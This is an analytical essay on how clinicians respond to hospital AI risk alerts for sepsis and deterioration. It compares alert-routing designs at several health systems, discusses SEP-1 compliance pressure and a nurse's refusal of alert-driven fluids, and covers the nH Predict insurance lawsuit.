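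Clinicians override other alerts without making a judgment about them. In *Desired Characteristics of a Clinical Decision Support System for Early Sepsis Recognition* (2022), a clinician at the University of Pennsylvania describes pressing the "no suspected sepsis" button many times "just to get it off the screen."

Researchers sometimes use patients' outcomes to judge whether clinicians were right not to act. Jang, Yoo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepCARS-Identified High-Risk Patients*, studied 830 ward patients at a Korean hospital whose scores on a cardiac arrest model had passed the alert threshold. Doctors did nothing beyond observation for 341 of them. For the other 489, they called in specialists, arranged a transfer to intensive care or made a formal decision to forgo life-sustaining treatment. Mortality was far higher among these 489, and Jang and colleagues conclude that the doctors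 had identified the patients in real danger.

The low mortality among observed patients suggests that many alerts needed no further action, but the paper gives two sets of figures. Mortality is 34.8% with intervention and 9.7% with observation in the abstract, but 38.2% and 1.8% in the results section. For the observed patients, the two rates correspond to about 33 deaths and six, a large difference when judging whether observation was safe. The mortality gap also exaggerates the doctors' skill at prediction, because forgoing life-sustaining treatment itself makes death more likely.

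### What a log must record

To tell whether a clinician's response to an alert came from judgment, deference or fatigue, a hospital needs to log what the clinician thought before the alert, what the alert showed, what the clinician finally decided and why. The table gives invented entries for five sepsis alerts.

| View before the alert | Final decision | Recorded reason | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
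| Sepsis unlikely | Antibiotics | "Protocol" | Deference |
| Sepsis unlikely | Antibiotics | Mottled skin found on examination | The alert prompted a useful second look |
| Sepsis suspected | Antibiotics | Blood culture already sent | The alert added little |
| Sepsis unlikely | No antibiotics | Loose pain pump, pulse falling | Considered override |
| None recorded | No antibiotics | None, dismissed in two seconds | Fatigue, or a repeat of an alert already answered |

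An ordinary log would show three acceptances and two overrides. TREWS's log also recorded the diagnoses clinicians entered, but it didn't record what they had thought beforehand, so it can't show how many of the 10,644 confirmations came from clinicians who already suspected sepsis.

The clinician's view before the alert is the hardest item to collect, because the clinician may not have thought about the patient by then. Hospitals can use substitutes, such as a worry that a nurse recorded at the last routine check or orders that staff had already placed. The reason for accepting or overriding an alert is easier to collect but less reliable, because a busy clinician may pick the first option on a menu. Asking for reasons in a random sample of both acceptances and overrides would take less time and wouldn't make refusing more work than accepting.

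*Hospital Digital Transformation, Nursing Data Burden, and Leadership and Governance Capacity*, a 2026 review, recommends that managers track response times, later harm to patients and how alerts are distributed across staff roles, rather than relying on the override rate alone.

### Deference in experiments, neglect on wards

Experiments suggest that clinicians often follow wrong advice, while hospital records suggest that they ignore much of the advice they get. The two findings are compatible because they measure different steps. A clinician acts on a wrong alert only if she reads it and then follows it:

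share of wrong alerts acted on = share read × share followed once read

Participants in an experiment read nearly all the advice, so researchers mainly measure how often people follow advice they have read. If ward staff read 13% of alerts and follow 60% of the wrong ones they read, they act on about 8% of all wrong alerts. Judged by the hospital's log, these staff would appear to neglect alerts, but in an experiment they would appear to defer to them.

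The second share may be lower on wards. In *Qualitative Study of Inpatient Hospital Medicine Interruptive Alerts and Clinical Decision Support* (2026), hospital clinicians said sepsis pop-ups were rarely accurate or informative. When clinicians at Johns Hopkins evaluated alerts on patients without sepsis, they confirmed about a quarter of them. That quarter overstates how often they deferred to the alert, because some of them would have suspected sepsis without it. The family doctors in Madrid likewise often made the same mistakes as the AI without seeing its suggestions.

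Staff can also accept a prediction without acting differently. *Emergency AI Faces Workflow Barriers* describes a tool that predicted which emergency patients would need admission. Doctors kept the authority to decide, but they often waited for test results, a specialist's agreement or a senior colleague before acting. As a result, earlier predictions didn't move patients out of the department any sooner. An experiment that asks for an immediate decision leaves out these delays.

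Lack of time may also cause both neglect and deference. Checking an alert properly takes several minutes, and clinicians who don't have them will tend to choose the quickest response. At the University of Pennsylvania, the quickest response was a button ruling out sepsis, and in the health system with the preselected lactate order, it was "accept." A hospital that made accepting easier than dismissing could turn neglect into deference and lower its override rate without clinicians examining any more patients.

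## Does it matter who receives the alert first?

A more accurate score doesn't give a busy clinician more time to check it, so some hospitals have changed who gets the alert. Duke University Hospital in North Carolina made this change after first sending automated alerts from NEWS, the points-based warning score, to ward nurses. The nurses developed alert fatigue, and the alerts did not reduce deaths or unplanned transfers to intensive care, according to the Duke Institute for Health Innovation.

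Whoever receives an alert first can often discard it, and a doctor cannot accept or refuse an alert that never reaches her. When a hospital chooses who receives alerts first, it therefore also decides how much of her authority the doctor can use.

### Remote nurses screen the alerts

Kaiser Permanente Northern California hides deterioration scores from ward staff at its 21 hospitals. Every hour, its model estimates each ward patient's risk of dying on the ward or needing an unplanned transfer to intensive care within 12 hours. When the risk reaches 8%, a specially trained nurse at another site reviews the patient's record and contacts the hospital's rapid response nurse, who assesses the patient and calls the patient's doctor. The doctor can start a rescue plan, request an urgent palliative care consultation, or both. The remote nurse then follows the patient and checks that staff meet the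 program's standards.

The remote nurse can stop a doubtful alert before it reaches the ward, and the doctor still decides on treatment. The rapid response nurses have time to respond because they work around the clock with no patients of their own, and because the model produces only about one new alert a day for every 35 patients. Hiding the scores also keeps ward staff from taking too much reassurance from a low one, since the model catches only 49% of deteriorations.

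Kaiser launched the program at 19 hospitals, one at a time, between August 2016 and January 2019. In *Automated Identification of Adults at Risk for In-Hospital Clinical Deterioration*, Escobar, Liu and colleagues (2020) compared 15,487 hospital stays in which an alert led to a response with 28,462 in which the patient reached the alert threshold before the hospital had started the program. Patients died within 30 days of reaching the threshold in 15.8% of the stays with the program and 20.4% of those without it. After adjustment for age, severity of illness and other conditions, patients in the program were 16% less likely to die (relative risk 0.84, 95% confidence interval 0.78 to 0.90).

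The staggered launch makes this better evidence than a before-and-after comparison. Some hospitals had the program while others were still waiting for it, so a general improvement in care across the region would have helped both groups. Unadjusted mortality was lower after the launch at all 19 hospitals. However, Kaiser randomized the order of only the first three hospitals, and the first six accounted for about three-quarters of the stays with the program.

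Escobar and colleagues could not find out what staff had done differently. Treatments and vital-sign checks were much the same with and without the program, and the researchers can't rule out that a broad change in hospital culture lowered mortality. Mortality hardly changed among patients who never reached the threshold (relative risk 0.97). This is weak evidence against a general improvement, because a new habit of watching the sickest patients closely would also have helped only those patients.

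The study also can't show whether hiding the scores helped, because the main analysis excludes the two pilot hospitals where Kaiser had displayed them to clinicians.

### The nurse and the doctor have to talk

Stanford sends its alert, based on Epic's Deterioration Index, to the patient's nurse and the junior doctors covering the patient. The nurse first checks the alert with a senior nurse on the unit. The protocol then requires a team discussion, or "huddle", in person or by phone within two hours of the alert. A Stanford workflow handout lists possible outcomes, including new orders, a transfer, a specialist consultation and a conversation with the family. If the patient's score stays high, the alert returns every 24 hours and prompts another huddle.

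Staff have to hold the huddle even if they all think the model is wrong. Stanford Medicine's *Using AI and Collaborative Workflows to Predict and Prevent Clinical Deterioration* (2023) explains why. In interviews before the launch, nurses and other staff who disagreed with a doctor about a patient's risk often said they did not feel empowered to act. Doctors often said they learned nothing new from the model, yet many had not taken the steps their own concern called for. The huddle gives nurses a chance to speak and keeps doctors from ignoring the alert, but doctors still decide on treatment.

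Doctors had more freedom than the protocol suggests. Stanford Medicine reports that staff followed the workflow about 70% of the time. A nurse contributed to every completed huddle, but doctors seldom filled in their part of the record. In a survey of 19 resident doctors, half said they took no action themselves after an alert, though many of them said the nurse contacted them anyway. Some said another discussion seemed redundant because they had just seen the patient.

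In *Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Intervention for Detecting Clinical Deterioration*, Gallo and colleagues (2024) estimated the effect by comparing patients just above the threshold of 65 with nearly identical patients just below it. In this method, called regression discontinuity, a sudden change in outcomes at the threshold is probably due to the alert and what follows it.

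Suppose that 26% of patients with a score of 60 later need emergency care, and that the share rises by one percentage point for each extra point of score. The trend predicts 31% at a score of 65. If only 20.6% of patients at 65 need emergency care, the estimated effect is the gap of 10.4 points. These percentages are invented, but the gap is the one Gallo and colleagues found. For emergency care, they counted calls to the rapid response team, transfers to intensive care and cardiac arrests. They also found no sign of a sudden change in patients' measured characteristics at the threshold.

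Four general medicine units admitted 9,938 patients during the study, but the main analysis used only 963. The 95% confidence interval ran from 0.8 to 20.1 points, so the benefit could be very small or very large. The estimate applies only to patients near the threshold, and a patient who scores 90 might benefit more or less than they did. Hakimzada, a hospital physician who summarized the study for The Hospitalist, notes that mortality did not fall, though a study of this size could easily miss a modest reduction.

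Because the study tested the alert and the huddle together, it doesn't show that alerting both the nurse and the doctor works better than alerting one of them.

### The software pages the rapid response team

RWJBarnabas Health, a hospital group in New Jersey, uses the same Epic score but sends its most urgent alerts, triggered when a patient's score passes 60, directly to the rapid response team's phones. A committee chose the team over the bedside nurse and the attending physician, the doctor in charge of the patient, to reduce administrative work and avoid delays, according to Becker's Hospital Review. The software withholds the alert if the patient is already receiving intensive or comfort care, or has had a rapid response or sepsis alert in the past six hours (Pennic, 2026, *RWJBarnabas Links Real-Time Epic EDI Alerts Directly to Rapid Response Teams*).

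In July 2026, the group published results in *NEJM AI* for 23,132 high-risk patients at 11 hospitals. RWJBarnabas Health (2026) reports in its press release that mortality fell from 23.1% before the program to 18.6% after it. Rapid response teams were active in 25.3% of high-risk stays before the program and 37.5% after, while transfers to intensive care did not rise significantly. After adjustment for risk, the odds of death fell by 18%. Applied to the original 23.1%, that reduction gives a mortality of about 19.8%, a drop of about 3.3 percentage points, compared with 4.5 in the raw figures.

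This comparison can't isolate the effect of paging the team, because RWJBarnabas also trained its staff and added alerts to the electronic record. Its researchers credit the combination. If training alone made nurses quicker to notice a failing patient, mortality would have fallen even without the pages. Any other improvements at the hospitals between the two periods would also make the program look more effective.

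Training can change which patients count as high risk. Suppose 231 of 1,000 high-risk patients die before a training program starts. Nurses then learn to check vital signs more often, and the extra readings put another 200 patients, most only mildly ill, over the high-risk threshold. If 10 of those 200 die, mortality among high-risk patients falls from 23.1% to 20.1% (241 of 1,200), although the program has saved no one. Adjusting for severity of illness may only partly correct for this.

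A hospital could isolate the effect of the page by giving every ward the same training and randomizing which patients' alerts reach the team. Escobar and colleagues describe an earlier randomized trial by Kollef and colleagues of alerts sent to a rapid response team. Patients whose alerts reached clinicians had shorter stays, but they were no less likely to die or to need intensive care. The trial was much smaller than Kaiser's study, so it could have missed a modest effect on deaths. Still, it is the closest test of direct paging, and it gives little reason to think the page alone explains RWJBarnabas's results.

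### Does an automatic page take authority from the ward?

Ward staff normally decide when to call the rapid response team, but they lose that choice when the software pages the team directly. A nurse who knows that a loose pain pump explains a patient's fast pulse can't stop the alert, and the team's visit may take it away from someone who needs it more.

On the other hand, the choice to call was not always free. The interviews at Stanford suggest that a junior nurse may hesitate to call the team if the doctor disagrees. An automatic page spares her that conflict and brings someone to the bedside who can examine the patient and hear about the pump. If the team only assesses and advises, the attending physician loses control over when a colleague arrives, but she gains a second opinion and still decides on treatment.

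The attending physician would lose real authority if the team could start treatment or move the patient over her objection. RWJBarnabas has a formal guideline that AI tools support physicians' own assessments and do not replace them. This protects a doctor who disagrees with the software, but it does not settle a disagreement between the attending physician and the team. A hospital that uses direct paging needs to state whose decision prevails and whether ward staff can cancel the team's visit.

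The page seems to leave some room for judgment. After the launch, more than 60% of high-risk stays still had no rapid response activation. Some of these patients were already in intensive care or receiving comfort care, but in other cases the team may have reviewed the alert and decided the patient didn't need a full response.

Pennic treats the steady rate of intensive care transfers as proof that earlier visits prevented some of them. That is possible, but the extra visits may also have gone to patients who would never have needed intensive care.

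### A specialist nurse takes the alert

After its failure with NEWS, Duke gave the alerts to rapid response nurses. Its first such system, Sepsis Watch, uses a neural network to predict sepsis in emergency patients. A nurse elsewhere in the hospital watches colored cards on a tablet that show each patient's risk. If a card shows high risk or sepsis, the nurse reviews the record and phones the emergency physician. The physician can agree to treat for sepsis, ask the nurse to keep watching, or say the patient does not have sepsis. If the physician agrees to treat, the nurse tracks each treatment step until it is complete.

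Sandhu, Lin and colleagues (2020) interviewed eight of these nurses and seven emergency physicians for *Integrating a Machine Learning System Into Clinical Workflows*. The physicians said they often ignored on-screen alerts but paid attention to a call from a person. They also found the calls disruptive, especially when the nurse had nothing new to tell them. One physician complained of getting a call about an hour after ordering every blood culture. So a nurse who screens alerts can still pass on a score that only reflects what the doctor already suspects. Duke later stopped requiring a call when the physician had already started treatment or clearly ruled out sepsis.

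The nurses had plenty of influence over when a physician heard about a patient, but little over what the physician then did. Some felt uneasy calling about a patient whose record was still nearly empty, so they waited for more information. Waiting helped them judge the case but used up some of the time gained from the model's early warning. When they did call, they generally accepted the physician's answer. One nurse explained that the physician knew the patient, whereas "I'm looking at a computer screen." Another thought an emergency physician would react badly to being told to start antibiotics, because the nurses and emergency physicians had no working relationship.

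At Duke, then, nurses mainly deferred to physicians. That protects the physician's authority, but a correct alert can fail because the nurse is reluctant to press the physician about it.

*The Human Body is a Black Box*, a case study by Sendak, Futoma and colleagues (2019), draws on 27 interviews and more than 30 hours of observation. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish studied how the system changed the nurses' work. In *Repairing Innovation*, she and Watkins argue that a new AI system disrupts relationships in a hospital and that someone has to repair them. At Duke, the rapid response nurses did most of that work. They had to present a risk score to a more senior colleague without seeming to challenge the colleague's competence. Hospitals often overlook and undervalue this effort.

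According to the interviews by Sandhu and colleagues, nurses grouped several patients into one call and avoided calling near a shift change. Some asked whether it was a good time to talk, and some opened with a detail from the patient's record to show that they had read it. These choices affect whether a physician listens, but measures of the model's accuracy don't capture them. A hospital that buys the same software without paying for the nurses' time would probably not get the same response.

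Duke's newer system predicts general deterioration within 12 hours on units for patients who need closer monitoring than an ordinary ward provides. It went live at Duke University Hospital in May 2025 and at Duke Raleigh Hospital in January 2026. At Raleigh, a specialist nurse receives a page, reviews the record and examines the patient. If the patient is actively deteriorating, the nurse calls the rapid response team and confers with the attending physician. If the concern is less urgent, the nurse notifies the patient's doctor and bedside nurse and checks on the patient over the next 24 hours.

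This gives the specialist nurse more authority than Sepsis Watch does, because she can combine the score with her own examination before deciding whom to involve. The page she receives lists the patient, the bed, the risk category and the time of the prediction, but not the reason for the high risk, although Duke plans to add clinical details. By mid-April 2026, the system had sent 3,966 pages about 1,437 stays at Duke University Hospital, nearly three per stay. At the nurses' request, Duke had lengthened the pause between pages about the same patient from four hours to six. Duke has not yet published results on deaths or transfers.

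### Showing the nurses' worry to everyone

Bedside nurses often sense that a patient is getting worse before the vital signs show it. They may check the patient more often or write more comments in the record, but a doctor who covers several units may never read those comments. CONCERN, a system from Columbia University and its partners, treats these changes in charting as signs that a nurse is worried.

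The model uses how often and when nurses record vital signs and comments, the content of their notes, and whether they have given optional drugs or withheld scheduled ones. *The Communicating Narrative Concerns Entered by Registered Nurses (CONCERN) Clinical Decision Support* (Rossetti, Dykes and colleagues, 2021), the trial's published plan, describes a green, yellow or red icon that appears beside the patient's name for both nurses and doctors. Clicking on the icon shows the factors behind its color. The researchers aimed to mark 2% to 3% of patients red and 20% to 25% yellow. Staff do not have to acknowledge the icon or respond to it.

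The researchers then ran a year-long trial in 74 hospital units with about 60,000 admissions, and randomly assigned each unit to have the icon or not. In-hospital mortality was 0.55% with CONCERN and 0.95% without it, or one fewer death for every 250 patients, according to NEJM Journal Watch. Columbia University Irving Medical Center's *Nurses and AI Collaborate to Save Lives* reports a reduction in the risk of death of over 35%. Patients in the CONCERN units were also about 25% more likely to move to intensive care, which suggests staff acted on the warnings.

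CONCERN's trial is the strongest evidence that any of these systems saves lives, because it randomly assigned which units had the system. The reduction in deaths is remarkably large for an icon that staff can ignore, so repeating the trial elsewhere would be valuable.

Like a sepsis score based on a doctor's own orders, CONCERN reflects what a clinician already suspects, but it passes the nurse's worry to a doctor who may not know about it. This spares the nurse a phone call she fears the doctor will resent. But she doesn't decide when the signal is sent, and the score can be wrong about how worried she is. In UCSF CODEX's *Q&A with Kelly Gleason, PhD, RN, FAAN, on the CONCERN study*, Gleason, a nurse researcher at Johns Hopkins, points out that charting habits vary between units and even between nurses on the same unit. A nurse may also be too busy with a patient to enter vital signs on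 time, so the score could stay low when she is most worried.

### Comparing the designs

These studies don't show which recipient is best. Kaiser and RWJBarnabas reported almost the same unadjusted drop in mortality, 4.6 and 4.5 percentage points, although only Kaiser routes alerts through a remote nurse before they reach the team. The results are hard to compare because Kaiser counted deaths within 30 days of the alert, while RWJBarnabas counted deaths in the hospital. They also used different models and thresholds.

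The hospitals also disagree about what counts as success. Stanford counted a call to the rapid response team as a bad outcome, because it hoped that an early conversation would make the call unnecessary. RWJBarnabas planned for more calls. Transfers to intensive care rose with CONCERN and fell at Kaiser, yet mortality fell in both studies. Changes in the number of calls and transfers are little use for judging an alert system unless one also knows how the patients fared.

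The response to an alert may matter more than small differences in accuracy. Epic's index was less accurate than NEWS in the comparison by Edelson and colleagues, but Stanford and RWJBarnabas reported better outcomes with Epic's index, while Duke's NEWS alerts to ward nurses achieved little. Differences between the hospitals could also explain this, and hospitals may be more likely to publicize successes than failures. A direct test would use the same score and training on every ward and randomize only who receives the alert.

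The designs also differ in how far they meet the five conditions of authority.

| Design | Information the score lacks | Time | Competence | Permission to refuse | Protection for refusing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kaiser | Rapid response nurse assesses the patient | Up to 12 hours' warning, with dedicated nurses | Trained remote nurses and ward staff | Doctor chooses the treatment | Unclear, and remote nurses check that staff meet standards |
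| Stanford | Nurse and doctor share what they know | Two hours, alongside other work | Alert states a 1 in 5 risk | Doctor may refuse treatment but not the huddle | Unclear |
| RWJBarnabas | Team examines the patient | Team can come at once | Critical care skills and staff training | Doctor may disagree with the score, but the ward can't stop the page | Written guideline supports physicians' judgment |
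| Duke, sepsis | Physician may have seen the patient, but the nurse sees only the record | Nurse has time, but the call interrupts the physician | Both said they lacked the knowledge to assess the model | Physician may say it isn't sepsis | Some physicians feared lawsuits at first |
| Duke, deterioration | Specialist nurse examines the patient | Nurse's role includes these checks | Specialist skills, but the page gives no reasons | Nurse decides whether to call the team | Unclear |
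| CONCERN | Nurses' worry, inferred from charting | No interruption or deadline | Half an hour of training planned | Nobody has to respond | No refusal to record |

The designs help clinicians most by giving them information and time. In the invented case of Hannah Weir, the night doctor who accepted a sepsis alert while two floors away from the patient, several of them would have helped her learn about the loose pain pump. Kaiser's rapid response nurse would have assessed the patient before calling her, Stanford's protocol would have required her to talk to the ward nurse, and RWJBarnabas's team could have gone to the bedside. The Sepsis Watch nurse, who reads the record from elsewhere, might also have missed the pump.

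But sending the alert to someone else first would not have given Weir permission to decline it, or protection if she did.

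## When does an alert become an order?

The obligation to act on a risk score comes from the hospital's rules and working conditions, not from the score itself. Even if the written policy leaves the decision to the clinician, refusing can be harder when a protocol specifies the next step, a deadline applies, managers track a target, a senior colleague expects compliance, or the shift is too busy for argument.

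### A nurse who refused

Adam Hart has been a nurse for 14 years at St. Rose Dominican Hospital in Henderson, Nevada. In Scientific American's *AI enters the exam room*, he describes a case from a few years ago. He was helping out in the emergency department when an ambulance brought in an elderly woman with dangerously low blood pressure. As he listened to the ambulance report, a sepsis flag appeared in the hospital's computer system. The charge nurse, who runs the shift, followed the protocol and told Hart to take the woman to a room immediately, measure her vital signs and start intravenous fluids.

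When Hart examined the patient, he saw a dialysis catheter below her collarbone. Her kidneys were failing, and he warned that a large volume of fluid could end up in her lungs. The charge nurse told him to give it anyway because of the alert. Hart refused. A physician overheard the argument and ordered dopamine, a drug that raises blood pressure without adding fluid.

A hospital spokesperson said the hospital could not comment on a specific case but sees AI as a tool that "supports, not supersedes" its staff's expertise and judgment.

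This is one nurse's account, and the article gives neither the charge nurse's version nor the patient's outcome, so it can't establish that the fluids would have harmed the patient. It also doesn't show how much the software influenced the charge nurse's instruction, because the ambulance crew had already reported very low blood pressure, and a charge nurse with a paper protocol and no AI might have given the same instruction.

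The woman may have had sepsis, as the alert indicated, but Hart objected to the fluids, and his objection would stand either way. A protocol is based on the balance of benefit and harm for a typical patient, which might justify giving fluids once the probability of sepsis reaches 10%. For a patient on dialysis, the harm is greater and the benefit smaller. If the harm equals the benefit, the threshold rises to 50%. If fluids would hurt the woman even if she had sepsis, no score could justify them.

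A standing protocol lets nurses start treatment before a doctor has seen the patient. This saves time, but someone made the decision before this patient arrived. At St. Rose, Hart had the information that mattered, and the physician, who had the power to change the plan, happened to be within earshot. Otherwise Hart would have had to obey or keep defying a more senior nurse, perhaps at some risk to his job and with no certainty about who would be liable.

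### Having to check every alert

Elven Mitchell is an intensive care nurse at Kaiser Permanente's hospital in Modesto, California, and serves on its rapid response team. He told Scientific American that hospital policy requires bedside staff to evaluate every alert from a centralized monitoring team. He estimates that about half of the alerts are false positives, and says the checks pull nurses away from patients already flagged as high risk. Kaiser replied that its AI monitoring tools are there to support clinicians, that care teams make the decisions, and that it rigorously tests the systems and monitors them continuously.

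Kaiser's reply is consistent with Mitchell's account, because care teams can be free to choose the treatment but still be required to go to the bedside. If Mitchell's estimate is right, one alert in two is correct, which is far better than the one in four to eight that Wong and colleagues found for Epic's newer sepsis model. But the burden of a compulsory check also depends on who has to do it. In the program that Escobar and colleagues studied at Kaiser's hospitals, the rapid response nurses had no patients of their own. The nurses Mitchell describes do, though it's unclear from the article whether he means the same program.

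Suppose a nurse is with a patient who has a 60% chance of needing intensive care when an alert arrives for another patient whose chance is 13%. If a rule requires her to evaluate every alert promptly, she must leave the patient at higher risk unless a colleague can go instead, so whether the rule does harm depends on staffing. Kaiser nurses have protested under the slogan "Trust Nurses Not A.I.", according to National Nurses United's *A.I.'s impact on nursing and health care*.

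An unclear deadline can also put pressure on staff. In 2023, UC Davis Health began a trial of the BioButton, a chest sensor that continuously tracks vital signs, on its bone marrow transplant unit. Melissa Beebe, a nurse and union representative there, says nurses asked how quickly they had to respond to its alerts and got few clear answers. The alerts indicated a change in vital signs but gave no specifics, so nurses couldn't easily tell which could wait. UC Davis dropped the device after about a year, saying its alerts had no clear advantage over existing monitors.

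It is hard to say how common such pressure is. Advisory Board (2024) reported a survey of nurses in which 40% of those whose employers used automated predictions of patients' outcomes and needs said they could not change the scores to reflect their own judgment. A nurse who can't change a score may still be free to ignore it, but her colleagues will still see a number she believes is wrong. In *AI is making hospital nursing professionals feel watched*, Diaz (2026) reports a survey in which 65% of hospital nursing professionals said their behavior was tracked. The figure doesn't show that managers track responses to alerts, but a nurse who thinks they do has a reason to complete every step, even those she considers pointless.

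### The AI Now report

Wells and Park (2026) argue in *AI Comes for Nursing* that hospitals are reorganizing nurses' work around AI tools, at significant risk to workers and patients. They wrote it for the AI Now Institute, a research group that campaigns against the concentration of power in AI companies. The report opens with Susan, a fictional nurse based on the experiences of several real ones, working a night shift. While she is checking on one patient, a remote "virtual nurse" whose name and location she never learns tells her to go to another who is at risk of falling. She is working that night only because she couldn't find anyone with the power to override the scheduling software.

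Wells and Park listed the tools that nurses named in focus groups, added others from industry and news sources, and refined the list using workshop feedback. They then examined three products in depth: Timpani, which schedules staff; Oxevision, which monitors patients; and Epic's charting tools. They left out older warning scores with fixed rules.

These methods are good for identifying the kinds of pressure nurses face, but they can't show how often nurses face them, and a composite story can't show that one nurse faced them all in a single shift. The report cites a union survey and a *Scientific American* article for its claim that employers expect nurses to use untested tools without guidance on who is responsible for errors, so it isn't independent support for Hart's account.

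It is most useful here for treating scheduling as part of the problem. Software that sets the number of nurses on a shift also affects whether any of them has time to question an alert, even if the alert system allows them to.

### What SEP-1 rewards

Hospitals have reasons of their own to want staff to follow sepsis protocols. SEP-1, the US government's measure of sepsis care, checks whether staff completed a series of steps:

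- a lactate test
- blood cultures before antibiotics
- prompt broad-spectrum antibiotics
- a set volume of fluid for patients with low blood pressure or high lactate
- drugs to raise blood pressure if shock persists
- a repeat lactate test

Each step has a time limit, and missing one can fail the whole case, according to *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis*.

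Under this all-or-nothing scoring, if every patient needed all six steps and staff completed each one 90% of the time, with unrelated lapses, the hospital would pass only 53% of cases (0.9 to the sixth power). The actual average pass rate is about 49%. A hospital that wants a higher rate has a strong incentive to automate the steps, for instance by preselecting the lactate order when an alert fires.

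The measure grades only the care of patients with sepsis, so giving needless antibiotics to someone without it doesn't lower a hospital's result. But a doctor who waits to be sure may fail a case. According to the review, the requirements may encourage unnecessary antibiotics, as well as fixed volumes of fluid for patients whose heart and lungs may not cope with them. Such overtreatment is hard to spot afterward because, as Dr. Patel points out in The Hospitalist, the clinician has broken no guideline and the documentation looks appropriate.

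Clinicians also can't be sure how much time they have. The time limits run from "time zero," which a reviewer sets later by deciding when sepsis began. In a study at three hospitals, reviewers agreed on time zero in only 36% of cases. A clinician who wants to be certain of meeting the measure is therefore safest starting treatment as soon as the alert arrives.

The fluid requirement is the most disputed step. It calls for 30 milliliters per kilogram of body weight, or 2.1 liters for a person who weighs 70 kilograms. Recent randomized trials found similar mortality whether doctors gave fluids sparingly or generously. But most patients had already received about 30 milliliters per kilogram before that point, so the trials provide little evidence on whether everyone needs that first dose.

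SEP-1 allows exceptions. It excludes patients who are receiving comfort care or who refuse treatment, and it accepts a smaller volume of fluid if the record states the amount and a reason, such as kidney failure. A physician or another prescriber has to make that entry, so a bedside nurse in Hart's position can't make the exception herself. Many prescribers may not know how to make it either. Of the 20 studies of SEP-1 training that the review describes, only one covered in depth how to document clinical judgment and use checklists in real time. A clinician who has learned the steps but not the exceptions will probably treat the steps as compulsory.

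### The case for making staff comply

Clinicians who rely only on their own judgment miss some failing patients. Dr. Brodkin, who answers Patel in the same article, writes that before hospitals had alerts, recognizing a failing patient often depended on individual vigilance, so care varied from one clinician to the next. When an alert requires a set response, a distracted doctor's patient gets the same first steps as everyone else's. The alert also leaves a record of the concern, which helps the hospital learn from cases that go wrong.

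There is some evidence that the required steps save lives. A large study comparing Medicare patients with similar characteristics found lower 30-day mortality among those whose care met SEP-1. But hospitals may fail the measure more often with complicated patients, such as those who develop sepsis in the hospital or have unusual symptoms, and these patients might die more often even with perfect care. Trials of an earlier protocol with strict targets for blood pressure and circulation found it no better than usual care.

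Alert programs can lead clinicians to complete more of the steps in sepsis care. At five emergency departments that combined automated monitoring with nurse navigators and remote consultations, compliance with the SEP-1 sepsis measure rose from 68.4% to 78.3%. Whether the additional steps saved any lives depends on whether those patients needed them.

Earlier studies allow a rough estimate of when requiring clinicians to follow alerts is better than letting them use their judgment. At Johns Hopkins, clinicians dismissed about 29% of the alerts they evaluated on patients with sepsis and 75% of those on patients without it. In the Michigan example, the model flagged 188 patients, 25 with sepsis and 163 without. If clinicians there dismissed alerts at the same rates, they would spare about 122 people unnecessary treatment but leave about seven septic patients untreated, at least for a while.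 Treating all 188 would be better only if the benefit to a septic patient were more than about 17 times the harm to a patient without sepsis.

Requiring a bedside examination easily passes that test as long as someone is free to do it, because the examination does almost no harm. Requiring antibiotics might pass in many cases, but requiring two liters of fluid for a patient on dialysis almost certainly would not. The case for requiring clinicians to examine a patient is therefore much stronger than the case for requiring them to treat one.

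A protocol can also make treatment the default and let a clinician stop it by recording a reason. A patient whose doctor forgets to order treatment still gets it, and a fact like Hart's dialysis catheter can still change the plan. But this works only if the person who knows the fact can at least pause the treatment. Hannah Weir's hospital also had a default, but she had to wake the senior physician to decline it.

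### A forecast as a target

A lawsuit over a health insurer's software tests how far employees can depart from a prediction when managers measure them against it. The software, nH Predict, compares a patient with similar past patients and forecasts how much care the patient will need after leaving the hospital. naviHealth, which UnitedHealth Group bought in 2020, uses it for older Americans in private Medicare plans. Many of its users are nurses or therapists with their own professional judgment, although they work for an insurer rather than a hospital and the software isn't an alert system.

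According to InsuranceNewsNet's *Minnesota judge*, the news outlet STAT reported that internal documents set a goal of keeping patients' rehabilitation stays within 1% of the forecast number of days. Potter (2026), a critic of the insurance industry, dates the target to 2023 in *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New* and writes that staff who missed it risked discipline. If the target applied to each patient, it would leave almost no room for judgment, since 1% of a 20-day stay is about five hours. If it applied to an employee's average, she could allow one patient a longer stay only by shortening another patient's.

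Patients and their families sued in November 2023. Star Tribune's *Lawsuit alleging UnitedHealthcare used faulty AI to deny coverage advances* reports that their original complaint cited STAT for the claim that the company disciplined and dismissed employees who did not follow the model. The lawsuit and the news reports are therefore not separate evidence for that claim.

| Question | Plaintiffs' allegation | UnitedHealth's position | Court's decision |
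|---|---|---|---|
| Did nH Predict decide coverage? | The company used it in place of physicians | Physicians decide all denials on medical grounds | None yet |
| Did staff have to follow it? | Yes, under threat of dismissal | Denied | None yet |
| Did the company know it was inaccurate? | Yes, because patients won over 90% of appeals against denied claims | Denied | None yet |
| Can the lawsuit continue? | All seven claims should proceed | The court should dismiss the case | Two contract claims can proceed |

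The decision in the last row comes from the US District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2025). At that stage the judge had to assume the plaintiffs' factual allegations were true, so the ruling does not confirm them. He dismissed the other five claims because federal Medicare law overrides them. The remaining question is whether the company kept its written promise that clinical staff and physicians would make coverage decisions.

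The 90% figure is the share of appealed denials that were reversed, not the model's error rate. According to Potter, the complaint alleges that only about 0.2% of patients appealed. For every 10,000 denials, that would mean 20 appeals and 18 reversals. Patients with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal, so the other 9,980 denials could have been right much more often. They could also have included many mistakes that nobody challenged.

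According to UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026), care coordinators (licensed professionals such as nurses and physical therapists) can approve care but not deny it. They refer doubtful cases to physicians, who review each patient's clinical information. The court's 2025 opinion recorded that the company denied "any use of nH Predict." The 2026 filing describes the software as a planning tool for patients and care teams, and disputes that it replaced physicians in denying coverage.

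Even if physicians make every denial, a target could influence the result. naviHealth has about 2,000 coordinators and about 122 physicians, and the coordinators choose which cases the physicians see. A coordinator under pressure to match the forecast might refer a patient for possible denial when she would otherwise have approved a longer stay. The company objected to handing over employees' pay and disciplinary records, saying that they were irrelevant and that the request was burdensome. Those records could help show whether it rewarded staff for matching the forecast or punished them for departing from it.

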